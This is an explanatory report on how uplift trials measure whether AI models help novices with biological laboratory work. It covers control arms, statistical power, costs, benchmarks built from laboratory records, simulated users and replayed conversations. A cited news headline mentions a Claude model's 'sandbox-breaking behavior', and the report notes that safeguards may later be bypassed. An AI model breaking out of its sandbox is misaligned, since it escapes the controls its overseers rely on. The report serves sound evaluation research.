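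Participants can use one model or several, and can work at a computer or in a laboratory. The Frontier Model Forum counts studies in both settings as uplift studies and says they typically compare a group that has the model with a group that doesn't. Without a control group, a test can show how well people do with a model but not whether the model improved their results.

The three studies below all had human users, many turns and a control arm, but they differ in most other ways.

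| Feature | Zhang and colleagues | Romero-Severson and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Computer | Laboratory | Laboratory |
| Time | 1.5 to 13 hours per task | About three days per attempt | 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks |
| Models | Several, chosen freely | One | Several, chosen freely |
| Control arm | Partly the same people, alternating | Separate people | Separate people |
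| Participants | 57 | 10 | 153 |

Long laboratory trials resemble real work more closely but produce few results per person. Hong and colleagues got one final outcome from each participant in eight weeks, while the ten people who did Zhang and colleagues' written tasks each answered many questions in about the same time. Of the three studies, only the pilot by Romero-Severson and colleagues has a result that can be attributed to a single model and so compared with that model's benchmark score. However, the pilot had only five people in each group, which limits what the comparison could show.

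### Who takes part and how much they learn about models

Researchers can't recruit bioterrorists, so they must decide which of a bioterrorist's characteristics matter and find other people who share them. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies in biology, cybersecurity and other fields. Several had used students or professionals, whose motives and constraints differ from those of real attackers. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, warn that two easily recruited groups may also differ from attackers. AI company employees may be more technically skilled than many attackers, and people with security clearances may know too much about the subject.

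This guidance isn't independent of the field's trials. Hong co-wrote the interview study, and Righetti, who helped run Active Site's trial, co-wrote the reporting standard.

A strict definition of "novice" excludes more people who might have managed without a model, but fewer participants will then finish a hard task, so the trial needs more of them to detect a difference. Whether the definition is strict or loose, researchers can record each participant's education, laboratory experience and familiarity with AI, as McCaslin and colleagues suggest, and check afterwards whether the model's effect depends on these factors. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* also calls for reporting participants' expertise in biology and their training with the model.

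Deciding whether to train participants to use models is harder, because training changes what the trial measures. An interviewee from an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that a complete beginner with chatbots would probably show little uplift, but the same person might succeed after six months of learning to use them. Most of the practitioners McCaslin and colleagues spoke to thought that participants should have training or experience if the aim is to find out the most a model can do. A trial of untrained people instead measures what beginners achieve today.

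If only the model arm gets a training course, its members may learn biology from the examples or become more confident. Active Site avoided this by giving its four-hour course to both arms and using generic exercises that didn't come from the study tasks. The course covered image tools, but many people in the model arm seem not to have used them. Hong and colleagues suggest that later trials train people more intensively and more often.

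### Keeping models out of the control arm

People in the control group of an uplift trial can open a chatbot on their phones, whereas control patients in a drug trial usually can't get the drug. Suppose a model raises success from 20% to 30%, and a fifth of the control group secretly uses it. The control group's success rate rises to 22%, the gap shrinks from ten percentage points to eight, and the trial needs about 60% more people to detect it.

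Besides blocking models in the control arm, Active Site blocked email and messaging, let participants read discussion forums but not post on them, and told them not to study the tasks at home. The two arms worked in separate spaces. This stops people from passing advice between arms, but it also means that a problem in one space affects only one arm. For example, a contaminated piece of shared equipment could ruin several people's samples, and the damage could look like an effect of the models.

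Pay can affect both how hard participants try and whether they cheat. Real attackers may be highly motivated, so McCaslin and colleagues recommend bonuses for reaching milestones as well as a decent hourly rate. But a bonus also gives participants in the control arm a reason to cheat. Zhang and colleagues paid a flat hourly rate for their written tasks, which reduced the temptation to cheat but may also have reduced effort. Some practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested letting participants admit to breaking the rules at the end of a trial, without penalty, so that researchers could exclude their data.

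Deciding what the control arm should be able to use is also becoming harder, because search engines now put AI summaries above their results and models write some of the pages underneath. A trial that removes all of this measures uplift over an earlier version of the internet. That comparison suits someone who wants to know what AI in general has added since, say, 2023, but it is less useful to a company deciding whether to release one more model, because its users already have access to others. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees wanted researchers to choose the comparison to fit the decision the trial will inform, and to report which one they chose.

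### Safeguards and changing models

A trial with safeguards switched off measures how much the model's knowledge can help. A trial with safeguards on measures how much the public product helps, but if it helps little, the reason could be that the model was weak or that it refused to answer. Researchers usually need the developer's cooperation to switch safeguards off. For biological risk, the trial without safeguards is probably more informative because someone may later find a way past them, though it is a poor estimate of what an ordinary customer could do on the day of release.

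The model can also change while the trial is running. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees, who was working on a cybersecurity study, noticed that what seemed to be the same model had started refusing more requests and that the earlier version was no longer available. If the change reaches everyone in the model arm at once, the comparison with the control arm is still fair, but the result reflects a mixture of two models. If only some participants get the update, the comparison itself becomes harder to interpret.

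*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) recommends fixing the model version for the whole study. Active Site instead gave the model arm new releases as they came out, so its result covers the best models available from late June to late August 2025. That was a reasonable way to measure what novices could do that summer, but the wrong choice for linking the result to any particular benchmark score.

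### Stand-in tasks, ethics and blinding

Laboratory trials of dangerous skills have to use harmless tasks. Active Site had participants make a virus that can't copy itself unaided, which Active Site says is generally considered simpler to build than influenza. Because the substitute is easier, failure is more informative than success. Novices who can't make the harmless virus even with a model's help would be unlikely to manage something harder in the same conditions, but those who can make it might still fail at the harder task.

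A single task covers only one route to a goal. An interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that finding no uplift on one route doesn't rule out uplift on routes nobody studied. Letting participants choose their own methods would cover more routes, but a laboratory would have to stock the equipment for all of them. Computer tasks allow more freedom, though many of the people McCaslin and colleagues interviewed doubted that such tasks were realistic substitutes for laboratory work.

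An ethics board and a biosafety committee approved Active Site's protocol. An advisory board of outside experts assessed the risks of publishing the results and authorised publication. Such reviews add months, and security concerns can limit what researchers may report. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees, three were never going to be published.

Participants always know whether they have a chatbot, so only the staff can be blinded. Active Site took more precautions to blind its staff than most trials need. An independent statistician assigned participants using a public source of random numbers, so that outsiders could check the assignment, and nearly all the staff didn't know who was in which arm. Two coordinators who did know carried the samples but took no part in judging them. These precautions require extra staff, and they don't remove the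 effects of participants' own expectations. Paskov and colleagues point out that those effects interfere with isolating what the model can do, but should be included when measuring realistic use.

Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses and the planned analysis before seeing the results, so that researchers can't pick whichever analysis looks best. Active Site replaced its registered statistical test with Fisher's exact test because too few people finished for the original to be reliable. The team made the change before learning who had been in which arm, and preregistration lets readers see the change. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to also record in advance which results would lead them to raise a model's risk level. Otherwise, a company could decide after the trial that the uplift it found was acceptable.

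### How many people a trial needs

Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. The number of people needed depends on the success rate without a model (p₁), the rate with one (p₂) and the average of the two (p̄). For a one-sided test at the 5% level with 90% power, the number in each arm is:

n = [1.645 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 1.282 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

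The 1.645 comes from the 5% significance level and the 1.282 from the 90% power. The formula divides by the square of the gap, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of people needed.

Active Site planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them on the three core tasks together. The numerator of the formula is then (1.062 + 0.804)², or about 3.48, and the denominator is 0.216², or about 0.0467. Dividing gives 74.6, which matches the paper's figure of about 75 participants per arm. The trial enrolled 76 in one arm and 77 in the other, so it was the right size for the effect its designers expected.

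Their expectation for the control arm came from pilot simulations of each task:

| Task | Assumed success, internet only | Actual success, internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 18% |
| Virus production | 42% | 12% |
| All three | 18.8% | 6.6% |

Multiplying the three assumed success rates gives 13%, the share of people who would complete all three tasks if success on each were unrelated to success on the others. The designers assumed that people who did well at cell culture would also tend to do well at virus production, which raises the figure to 18.8%. The actual rate for cell culture was almost exactly what they assumed, although the paper elsewhere calls it much higher than anticipated. Their assumed rates for the other two tasks were off by a factor of more than three.

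With 6.6% of the control arm finishing, a model that doubled the rate would raise it to 13.2%. The formula then gives (0.695 + 0.538)² ÷ 0.066², or 349 people per arm. That is more than four times as many as Active Site had, and Fisher's exact test would need somewhat more. Kelly and colleagues want a significance level of 0.5% instead of 5% for new causal claims. In a one-sided test, that stricter level would raise the number to about 610 per arm.

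The low completion rate is also why Hong and colleagues' trial had so little power to detect a doubling of the odds of completion. They estimated the power at about 36% for a doubling and 73% for a tripling. Doubling the odds would raise the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12.4%, and the formula gives a power of about 34% for that increase.

The studies that Paskov and colleagues' interviewees had worked on had a median of 110 participants, or 55 in each of two arms. With a 20% success rate in the control arm, a trial of that size has 90% power only if the model arm's success rate is about 46% or higher. Many uplift trials can therefore reliably detect only very large effects.

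### Final success or progress along the way

Designers can detect the same relative effect with fewer people by choosing an outcome that more participants reach. Suppose a model makes people one and a half times as likely to succeed. If 6.6% of the control arm succeeds, the gain is 3.3 percentage points, and the trial needs nearly 1,200 people per arm. If 40% succeeds, the gain is 20 points, and the trial needs about 105 per arm.

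Active Site's summary emphasizes individual tasks and steps because the overall success rate is poorly suited to showing a difference between the arms. Someone who fails any core task fails the whole sequence, so the overall rate falls quickly as tasks are added. Cell culture was much better suited to showing a difference because about half of the control arm succeeded at it.

Measuring intermediate steps can overstate how much a model helps, because it could help many people start a task that none of them finish. It also gives researchers more chances to mistake noise for an effect, unless they define the steps and how to combine them before collecting data. A sensible compromise would be to keep end-to-end success as the main outcome, register a small number of steps in advance, and run a pilot large enough to show whether anyone can complete the task without a model. Active Site's pilots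 made the tasks look easier than they were.

### What a trial costs

Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, according to Righetti's post for METR. He estimates that VCT cost $0.4 million and gives $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. A large laboratory trial can therefore cost less than a large benchmark, though almost five times as much as a specialised one. Developers can rerun a benchmark on the next model at little extra cost, while a new trial needs new participants.

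The trial also took four people's full attention for more than a year, although participants were in the laboratory for only eight weeks. The rest of the time went on designing and piloting the tasks, getting ethics approval, recruiting people and analysing the results. Righetti thinks later trials could be quicker and that the shortage of people who can organise them is a bigger obstacle than money. Four new leading models came out while the trial was running.

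The total cost works out to about $12,400 for each of the 153 participants. At that price, a trial with 350 people per arm would cost nearly $9 million. Righetti says most of the costs are fixed, so the true figure would be lower, but 700 people would still need bench space, materials and supervision for eight weeks.

### A trial that could test the benchmarks

Whatever these choices, a trial that lets participants choose their models can't show whether a higher-scoring model helps more. Comparing participants who mostly used the top-scoring model with those who preferred another could mislead, because people who know which model is strongest may also be better at using models, or better at biology. Their success would then make the top model look more helpful than it was.

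The bias can also go the other way. A participant who gets stuck with one model may take the problem to a second, which would then receive the hardest problems and appear to do worse. And if someone consults Claude and Gemini in the same hour and then succeeds, researchers can't tell which model helped. Recruiting more people reduces random error but doesn't solve these problems.

Participants who can choose freely among models can use one to check another. The Frontier Model Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges*, which appears to describe an earlier stage of Active Site's trial, mentions testing a single leading model. The later design was more realistic, but its result can't be linked to one model's score.

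To measure directly how well benchmark scores predict novices' success, researchers would choose several models with widely spaced scores and randomly assign each participant to one of them. All participants would have the same interface, training and tasks. The researchers would fix the model versions, block access to other models and switch off safeguards, because frequent refusals could make a capable model look like a weak one. A comparison group with only internet access would let them measure each model's uplift. They could then check whether success rose with the benchmark score and by how much.

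RAND's 2024 trial and the British trial of medical chatbots already used this design, giving different groups different models. But RAND's trial was very small, and neither trial included enough models to test whether benchmark scores predict how much a model helps.

The number of models matters as much as the number of participants when testing whether benchmark scores predict usefulness. If the two were unrelated, three models would rank in the same order on both one time in six by chance. With four models the chance is one in 24, and with five it is one in 120. A trial with thousands of participants but only two models could measure precisely how much more one helped than the other, but the models would differ in many ways besides their scores, and any of these could explain the result.

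Each model also needs its own group of people, and the differences between models are likely to be smaller than the difference between having a model and having none. A trial would need nearly 220 people per arm to have 90% power to detect a gain as large as the one in Active Site's cell culture task. If one model raised success to 69% and another to 62%, detecting the difference would take about 790 people per arm. Because a separate arm needs more participants, Righetti's claim that adding another model is straightforward once a trial has its participants is true only of adding it to a menu that everyone can use. An interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that an interactive evaluation is "not a static benchmark that you can just re-run" when reviewers ask for results on another model.

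A four-model laboratory trial on that scale looks impractical. A computer-based version would be much easier, because each participant could use a different model for each new question, in random order. Comparing each person's results across models removes the effect of differences in ability between participants. Switching models wouldn't work as well in the laboratory, where someone who learned to keep cells alive with the first model would still know how when using the second. In the computer-based version, researchers could also run each model alone on the same questions, so that its score and the participants' results would be based on the same material.

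Researchers would also need older models such as o3, because the current leaders' VCT scores are too close together. Developers would have to keep those models available, which Paskov and colleagues' interviewees already want for other reasons. Newer models also handle careless questions better, so a rise in novices' success from o3 to a 2026 model wouldn't prove that the ability VCT measures caused it. The result would still be enough for forecasting if both abilities kept improving together. The trial probably wouldn't show which benchmark forecasts best, since Righetti notes that scores in different fields appear to be highly correlated.

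Righetti also mentions a continuous trial that would recruit new participants as new models come out. Over a few years, it would cover a wide range of scores without one very large intake. But people are getting better at using chatbots, so next year's participants might do better than this year's even with the same model. Researchers would have to randomly assign the participants in each intake to either the new model or an older one, so that they could separate improvement in the models from improvement in the people.

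## Whether automated tests can stand in for human participants

Large laboratory trials are slow and expensive, so researchers have good reason to look for faster, cheaper substitutes. They could build benchmarks from the records of real laboratories, have a second language model play the user, or send a newer model the messages that novices wrote in an earlier trial. Each method tests a different part of the inference from a model's benchmark score to how much it helps novices.

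| What has to hold | Benchmarks from laboratory records | Simulated user | Replayed messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| The questions sample what the task needs | Tested | Depends on the tasks chosen | Tested for the recorded task |
| The model answers a novice's own wording well | Untested | Tested if the simulation is realistic | Tested until the conversation changes |
| The novice recognises good advice and acts on it | Untested | Tested if the simulation is realistic | Untested |
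| Text and images suffice for hands-on work | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| The internet alone would not have served as well | Untested | Untested | Untested |

### Benchmarks built from laboratory records

Unlike VCT, several newer benchmarks start from work that scientists actually did, which should make them better samples of what a laboratory task requires.

OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced BioBasicsBench on 6 November 2026. The benchmark gives AI agents (models that can work through files and use tools on their own) 100 routine tasks interpreting raw experimental data. Many older benchmarks use charts and images that scientists had selected for publication. OpenAI worries that these selected figures leave out the failed experiments, unclear images and conflicting observations of ordinary laboratory work. In the onion exercise, the raw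 data would be the student's own blurry photograph instead of a clean textbook picture. A model that reads such photographs well could help only those beginners who think to send one.

Benchling, which sells research software to biotechnology companies, built BenchBench-Protocol from the changes scientists make when trying to get a published procedure to work in their own laboratory. Experts found these changes by studying thousands of real experiments, and several experts reviewed them before they became tasks. Scientists also supplied real protocols and checked both the tasks and the scoring rubrics, according to the acknowledgments in *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026).

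Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at 59.2%, followed by GPT-5.6 at 47.1% and the open-weight model Kimi K3 at 45.7%. Singhal's *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?* describes answers that sounded sensible but ignored calibration, or treated a sample as pure despite visible evidence that it wasn't. Models also missed small changes in physical technique that can ruin an experiment. Noticing those changes comes close to the bodily kind of tacit knowledge, but a model's ability to notice them doesn't show that a novice could carry out the technique.

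*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), a Gamow Labs benchmark unrelated to the older LAB-Bench, tests whether agents can decide what to do next. It uses 20 decision points from unpublished records in drug discovery and genomics. At each one, the agent gets the records that existed at the time, without the laboratory's interpretation or decision. Its answer then has to meet 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory decided.

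GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%, while Grok 4.7, Muse Spark 1.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored between 18% and 30%. Astra's 95% interval is wide, from 34% to 48%, because there were only 20 tasks and one attempt at each. The agents did best at identifying what something was (47% of criteria met) and worst when they had to choose, commit or rank (21%). No agent met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first. These low scores don't always mean bad decisions, since another competent laboratory might have chosen differently from the one that supplied the answer.

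Another OpenAI benchmark, MedChemBench, shows a similar weakness. Introduced in OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?*, it has 99 problems from published medicinal chemistry research. GPT-6 Astra earned 83.3% of the available credit overall, but only about half of the credit for selecting compounds and predicting their numerical properties. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 推出 MedChemBench 基准，评估 AI 辅助药物研发能力*, a Chinese news report, OpenAI cautions that the results don't establish whether a model can improve laboratory decisions. Each response was a single attempt with no tools, feedback or new experiments.

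The publishers of these benchmarks all have a commercial interest in them. Gamow offers to produce similar tasks at scale, and Benchling offers to help companies evaluate and improve their AI. Buntz (2026) reports in *Benchling envisions vibe coding cutting R&D app development time* that Benchling also hopes to extend AI agents to laboratory work under human supervision. Both companies benefit if models look weak in ways that better laboratory data could fix. OpenAI sells some of the models it tests and benefits if they appear to be improving. These interests don't make the scores wrong, but outside researchers should repeat the tests before anyone relies on the scores for a safety decision.

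These benchmarks sample laboratory work better. But a professional laboratory's records include problems that a novice may never reach, and omit mistakes that no professional would make. The benchmarks also don't involve novices asking the questions, or compare the models' help with what the internet could offer.

### What LabBench's one-sentence hints revealed

Reilly and colleagues checked whether their hardest criteria could be met. They took five central decisions that every agent had got wrong, added one sentence to each task, and ran GPT-6 Astra again. Each added sentence pointed to evidence Astra already had, without stating the answer. Astra got all five decisions right, and its score rose on all five tasks.

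| Task | Original score | Score with one added sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the next two experiments in a drug study | 20% | 75% |
| Reviewing a model of chromosome structure | 23% | 64% |
| Selecting candidate gene transcripts | 50% | 82% |
| Comparing evidence across datasets | 35% | 60% |
| Choosing how to prepare a sample | 35% | 40% |

Astra had only one attempt at each hinted task, but luck is unlikely to explain five changed decisions. Even if it had a 50% chance of getting each one right on a second try, it would get all five right only about 3% of the time. Some of the improvement may come from making the agent take a second look, so a neutral sentence, such as a request to check the answer again, would be a useful comparison.

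The researchers conclude that the models have the knowledge but don't reliably recall it, and that the hints add no biology. The second claim is true but gives the models a little too much credit. In the drug study, four of the five agents had designed the right experiment but ranked it second. Astra's hint was to rank first the experiment that could distinguish a cause from a bystander. It contains no biological facts, but it supplies much of the judgement that the task was meant to test, and its writer knew the right answer.

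An experienced biologist might give the model this kind of direction without thinking about it. A novice usually couldn't, because novices often don't know which part of the evidence matters. A teacher looking at the onion slide might tell the student to ask about the dark rims of the circles, but the student thinks the circles are cells and has no reason to mention the rims. The same model could therefore be much more useful to the teacher than to the student, and a single standalone score can't describe both. The score without hints is probably closer to what the student would get. The experts' larger gains in OpenAI's GPT-4 trial weakly support this explanation.

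Some hints, however, are general enough for beginners to use. For example, a hint to start with the experiment that could separate cause from coincidence would suit many projects. A guide for novices could list such hints, or a developer could build them into a product. A low LabBench score is therefore poor evidence that a model can't help, since one added sentence can bring out much more of its knowledge.

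### Simulated laboratories

A benchmark made from old records can't show an agent the result of an experiment that nobody ran. *Autonomous Science Bench* (2026) notes that most benchmarks for science agents fix their data before the agent starts. In its own tasks, agents gather evidence from a laboratory on a limited budget, and the measurements come from published experiments. *TwinLab-Bench* (2026) uses software "twins" of real laboratories, and these twins must return realistic readings for whatever experiments an agent designs.

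Making those readings realistic is difficult. When a language model had only a description of the task, 41% of its replies differed from the real laboratory's record, and 31% changed when the same request was repeated. Giving it the laboratory's raw materials cut these figures to 14% and 8%. The purpose-built agent in *TwinLab-Bench* reduced them to 2% and 4%. Errors are easy to count where a real record exists, but there is no such record for an experiment that no laboratory has run.

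A simulated laboratory provides feedback, which VCT does not, but the agent receives it directly rather than relying on a beginner to notice and describe what happened.

Some tests also replace the beginner's physical lab work with a robot or a simulation. In three validation experiments for *ABC-Bench*, a laboratory robot ran scripts that OpenAI's o4-mini-high had written and assembled DNA with the expected sequences. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of a Sequitur Research test that measured how much of a simulated wet-lab workflow GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out alone.

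Automated tests are a poor guide to how well novices perform with a model's help. Every agent tested for *ABC-Bench* outperformed the median expert on all three tasks, but in Zhang and colleagues' study, novices with models scored zero on one of the benchmark's coding tasks. The models and the scoring may have differed between the studies, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Simulated users

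A simulated user is a language model that a tester instructs to play a person with limited knowledge. It generates questions for the model under test, then generates its next question or action based on the replies. A tester could run thousands of these conversations in a day and repeat them for every new model. Simulated users can stand in for human participants only if their results match those of real people.

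*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) compared language models' accuracy on general questions with the accuracy of people using them. People answered 396 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and general knowledge, by talking to one of two models. The study collected 7,336 conversations, along with results for people working alone and models working alone. The models' accuracy alone did not predict the accuracy of people using them, and the two differed significantly in several subjects, including mathematics, physics and moral reasoning.

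Chang and colleagues then trained a simulated user on part of this data. Training raised the correlation between its estimates and real users' accuracy by more than 20 points on questions it had not seen. This is encouraging, because a simulator of this kind can reduce the number of participants that later tests need. But researchers must first collect conversations with real people to train it, and this one used thousands.

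A high correlation also wouldn't guarantee a good estimate of uplift. Suppose a simulator overestimates people's scores by 20 percentage points on every question. Its predictions would correlate perfectly with the real results, because the differences between questions would be correct, but its estimate of uplift would be 20 points too high. To forecast results with a new model, researchers would also need to test the simulator on a model absent from its training data, not just on new questions for the same two models.

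Medical advice is a harder test than MMLU because users have to describe the problem themselves. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean et al., 2025) reports a British trial of medical chatbots. The models alone identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases, but participants using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. Neither conversations with simulated patients nor standard tests of medical knowledge predicted the real participants' failures.

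One likely reason is that a language model playing a patient works from a written scenario, so it can list every symptom clearly and will usually interpret the reply correctly. Real patients leave things out, misread answers and lose patience.

This could be a bigger problem in biology. A model playing a student still has information about what dark-rimmed circles on a slide usually are, and that may influence which details it includes even when it is instructed to act ignorant. It also has no slide to look at, so the tester has to write down in advance everything the student could see or have another model invent it, which introduces the errors that *TwinLab-Bench* found.

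The control arm is even harder to simulate. A simulated novice without the chatbot is still a language model with a web browser. It would probably do far better than the real novices in Zhang and colleagues' study, who got about 5% of answers right with only the internet. Researchers could combine simulated results for the model arm with real results for the control arm, but then any difference between simulated and real novices would look like uplift.

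Tests with simulated people can still find weaknesses in models. *MentalHospital* (2026) placed 12 language models, eight human experts and 14 medical trainees in a virtual psychiatric hospital. The trainees beat Baichuan-M2, the strongest of the specialised medical models, by an average of 27 percentage points on five objective measures. But the human experts scored 1.22 for expressed empathy, compared with 2.16 for the best models. The experts may really have been less empathetic, or the rating may have favoured the wordy sympathy that chatbots tend to produce. Ratings from real patients would help decide between these explanations.

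The interface can also affect test results. Testers usually reach a model through its API, which lets other software connect to it, while most novices use a chatbot. As its title indicates, *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) disputes the assumption that the two give the same results. Tests in which a simulated user talks to a model through the API could therefore be misleading about the chatbot that people use.

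Standalone scores probably fail to predict people's results in biology, as they do in medicine and general knowledge, since Zhang and colleagues found much the same with novices on MBCT and LAB-Bench. The gap between the scores and people's results is less likely to be the same size. People answering an MMLU question start with the complete question, which should make the gap smaller than it would be for a novice describing an experiment. The medical participants had to choose what to say, but they couldn't act on the advice and come back a week later. Someone in a laboratory can, and may discover a misunderstanding that way, but also has more opportunities to fail after understanding the advice.

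### Replaying novices' messages to newer models

In a replay test, researchers send a newer model the messages that people wrote during an earlier trial, then have experts grade the replies or check them against an answer key. This avoids having to invent a realistic novice. Rodriguez and colleagues reanalysed Active Site's transcripts and reported that 2026 models avoid several consequential mistakes that the original models made.

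Participants' messages contain the vague wording and missing details that benchmark authors tend to remove. Because every model gets the same messages, the comparison doesn't depend on which participants used which model. Researchers could replay one set of messages to o3 and several later models, then see whether the models with higher VCT scores gave better advice. This would be a cheap partial test of whether benchmarks rank models correctly.

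The main limit is that a recorded user can't respond to a different answer. Suppose the onion student wrote, "My cells look round, is that normal?" The old model explained that some cells are round, and she then asked, "How many should I draw?" A newer model might answer the first message by asking whether the circles have dark rims. The student would have looked and replied, but the transcript contains only her question about drawing.

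Researchers can handle this in several ways, all with drawbacks. One is to replay only the first message of each conversation, which avoids the mismatch but ignores everything that follows. A grader who sees only the newer model's first reply may also mark a useful question as a failure to answer, which would penalise the model for asking what a good teacher would ask.

Researchers can also keep the old conversation up to a certain point and have the newer model write the next reply. The conversation then makes sense, but it contains the older model's mistakes. The newer model might repeat them because they are already there, or it might get credit for correcting mistakes it would never have made. The user's later messages may also contain details that the older model asked for, which makes the newer model's task easier than if it had handled the whole conversation.

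A third approach is to let a simulated user take over once the conversation changes. This keeps the real opening message, but the rest of the conversation depends on how realistic the simulation is. New participants could take over instead, but that would require another study with people.

The recordings also include only the questions that people asked. As Active Site's participants lost faith in the models, some may have stopped asking questions that a better model would have encouraged. The trial's Claude records lack uploaded files, so if a participant uploaded a DNA sequence and asked what to do with it, a replay would test the newer model on a different problem.

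Even accurate replay measures only the quality of the advice. In an invented example, replay shows correct advice on an essential step rising from 40% of conversations to 90%. If novices follow correct advice 60% of the time, 40% of those who follow it succeed at the bench, and everyone else fails, the success rate would rise by 12 percentage points (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4). Replay provides only the increase in correct advice. Measuring how often novices follow the advice and then succeed requires watching people use it.

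## The case for interactive evaluations alongside benchmarks

Replaying old conversations can show whether a newer model gives better advice, but someone still has to watch beginners use that advice. Several researchers therefore want uplift trials to run regularly alongside the benchmarks. Their argument has four premises:

- Decisions about releasing a model, and about its safeguards, depend on what people can do with it.
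- A benchmark has no human user, and nobody has to carry out the model's advice.
- An uplift trial has users and, if it takes place in a laboratory, they have to do the hands-on work too.
- Trials are affordable at some useful frequency.

Benchmarks are worth running alongside trials because a developer can run a benchmark on every model before releasing it, whereas a trial takes months and covers only a few models. The four premises alone don't establish this, since someone could accept them all and still want trials instead of benchmarks.

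### Who argues for both

Zhang and colleagues argue for sustained, interactive evaluations because novices in their study often scored lower than the models they used. They also want to know at what stage a model helps, when it stops helping and whether it ever makes things worse. Computer-based trials would be enough for this version of the argument.

Active Site's version of an interactive evaluation requires a laboratory. Active Site compares high benchmark scores to memorising a driver's manual, which is a poor guide to how someone will handle a car. It wants to repeat its trial regularly, because both users and models improve. It also wants to extend the method to PhD students, other practical skills such as chemical synthesis, and AI tools for biological design.

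In his post for METR, Righetti proposes that companies keep testing every model with benchmarks while researchers run an in-depth trial about twice a year to check what the scores mean. He writes that trial results may be "first among equals" but are still one source of evidence among several.

Active Site runs such trials, Righetti helped run one, and Scale AI, which led the work with Zhang, sells tests to AI developers. These interests don't make the argument wrong, but the premise about affordability deserves more scrutiny when it comes from people who run trials.

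### When a trial would change a decision

A trial can inform a decision only if its result could change what the developer does. Anthropic writes that when its safeguards are already strong enough, it may go into less detail about whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. If a company will apply the same biology filters whether novices gain two percentage points or twenty, a novice trial won't affect the release.

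A trial could still affect how strict the filters are. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the filters on Claude Fable 5.2 block most biology research tasks. Anthropic recorded about 40% fewer biology blocks in early testing than with the previous version. Biologists whose work is still blocked have to apply for Mythos 5.2, the same model with looser safeguards, which Anthropic offers to organisations doing beneficial biomedical research (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). If a trial found hardly any uplift on some kind of work, Anthropic would have a reason to stop blocking it.

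A trial would matter even more to a company considering an open-weight release, because anyone could download the model and run it without the developer's filters. The company couldn't rely on safeguards, so its decision would depend much more directly on how much the model helps novices.

### What benchmarks are still good for

Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, show why the speed of benchmarks matters even to a company that runs human trials. Anthropic ran automated tests on several snapshots (versions saved during development), but human trials took too long to run on each one, so participants used a single earlier snapshot. The company then compared automated scores and concluded that this snapshot was about as capable as the final model. Without the benchmarks, it would have had to decide whether to release the final model using trial results from an earlier version,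 without those scores to show how similar the two were.

The other traditional use of benchmarks is to rule out risk while scores are low. This works only if a model that can't answer the questions can't help anyone else answer them. On the HLE questions in Zhang and colleagues' study, the best model alone scored 21.1% and novices with models scored 27.8%. If a company had treated any score below 25% as safe, the best model would have passed, even though novices using models scored above that limit.

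The comparison used only 18 questions, and HLE has no special connection to biological risk. But it suggests that users can do better with a model than the model's standalone score, so a company that uses a low score to rule out risk needs a safety margin.

Nobody knows how big that margin should be. If a model gets almost nothing right, its users will do about as well as they would with only the internet, so very low scores were decent reassurance about early models. A score of 20% on an all-or-nothing test like VCT was never as reassuring, because a model with that score may still have a lot of partial knowledge.

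Benchmark scores no longer provide that reassurance once models outscore experts. The Mythos Preview system card omits the biological and chemical tests that an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.5, had already saturated, meaning that it scored too high for the tests to be informative. Anthropic also writes that Mythos Preview saturates many of the company's most concrete, objectively scored evaluations, and that the remaining methods involve "more fundamental uncertainty".

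Models score low again on harder benchmarks, but a low score is reassuring only if the dangerous task requires the skill that the benchmark tests. For example, no agent met more than about 41% of the criteria in Gamow Labs' LabBench. If Jia and colleagues are right that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills, a model's trouble choosing the next experiment in a drug study isn't reassuring.

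New benchmarks may not stay hard for long either. Righetti says that models seem to beat most benchmarks within months, which makes them more expensive than they look if their main value was in showing that models were still worse than experts. At his figure of $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, showing this with benchmarks that each lasted six months would cost $5.8 million a year, which is more than the cost of two trials at Active Site's price.

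Ruling out risk is also difficult with trials. Active Site's results were compatible with models raising the share of novices who finish the core tasks by 6.9 percentage points. A bigger trial could narrow the range of plausible effects, but someone would still have to decide how large a gain is tolerable.

### A trial and benchmarks on the same model

The Mythos Preview card includes a trial in which PhD-level biologists with no weapons expertise had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult, published virology procedure. Graders marked the protocols against a 96-point rubric that included 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

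| Group | Size | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 6 people | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 people | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 people | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working as an agent | 5 runs | 4.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 people | 5.6 |

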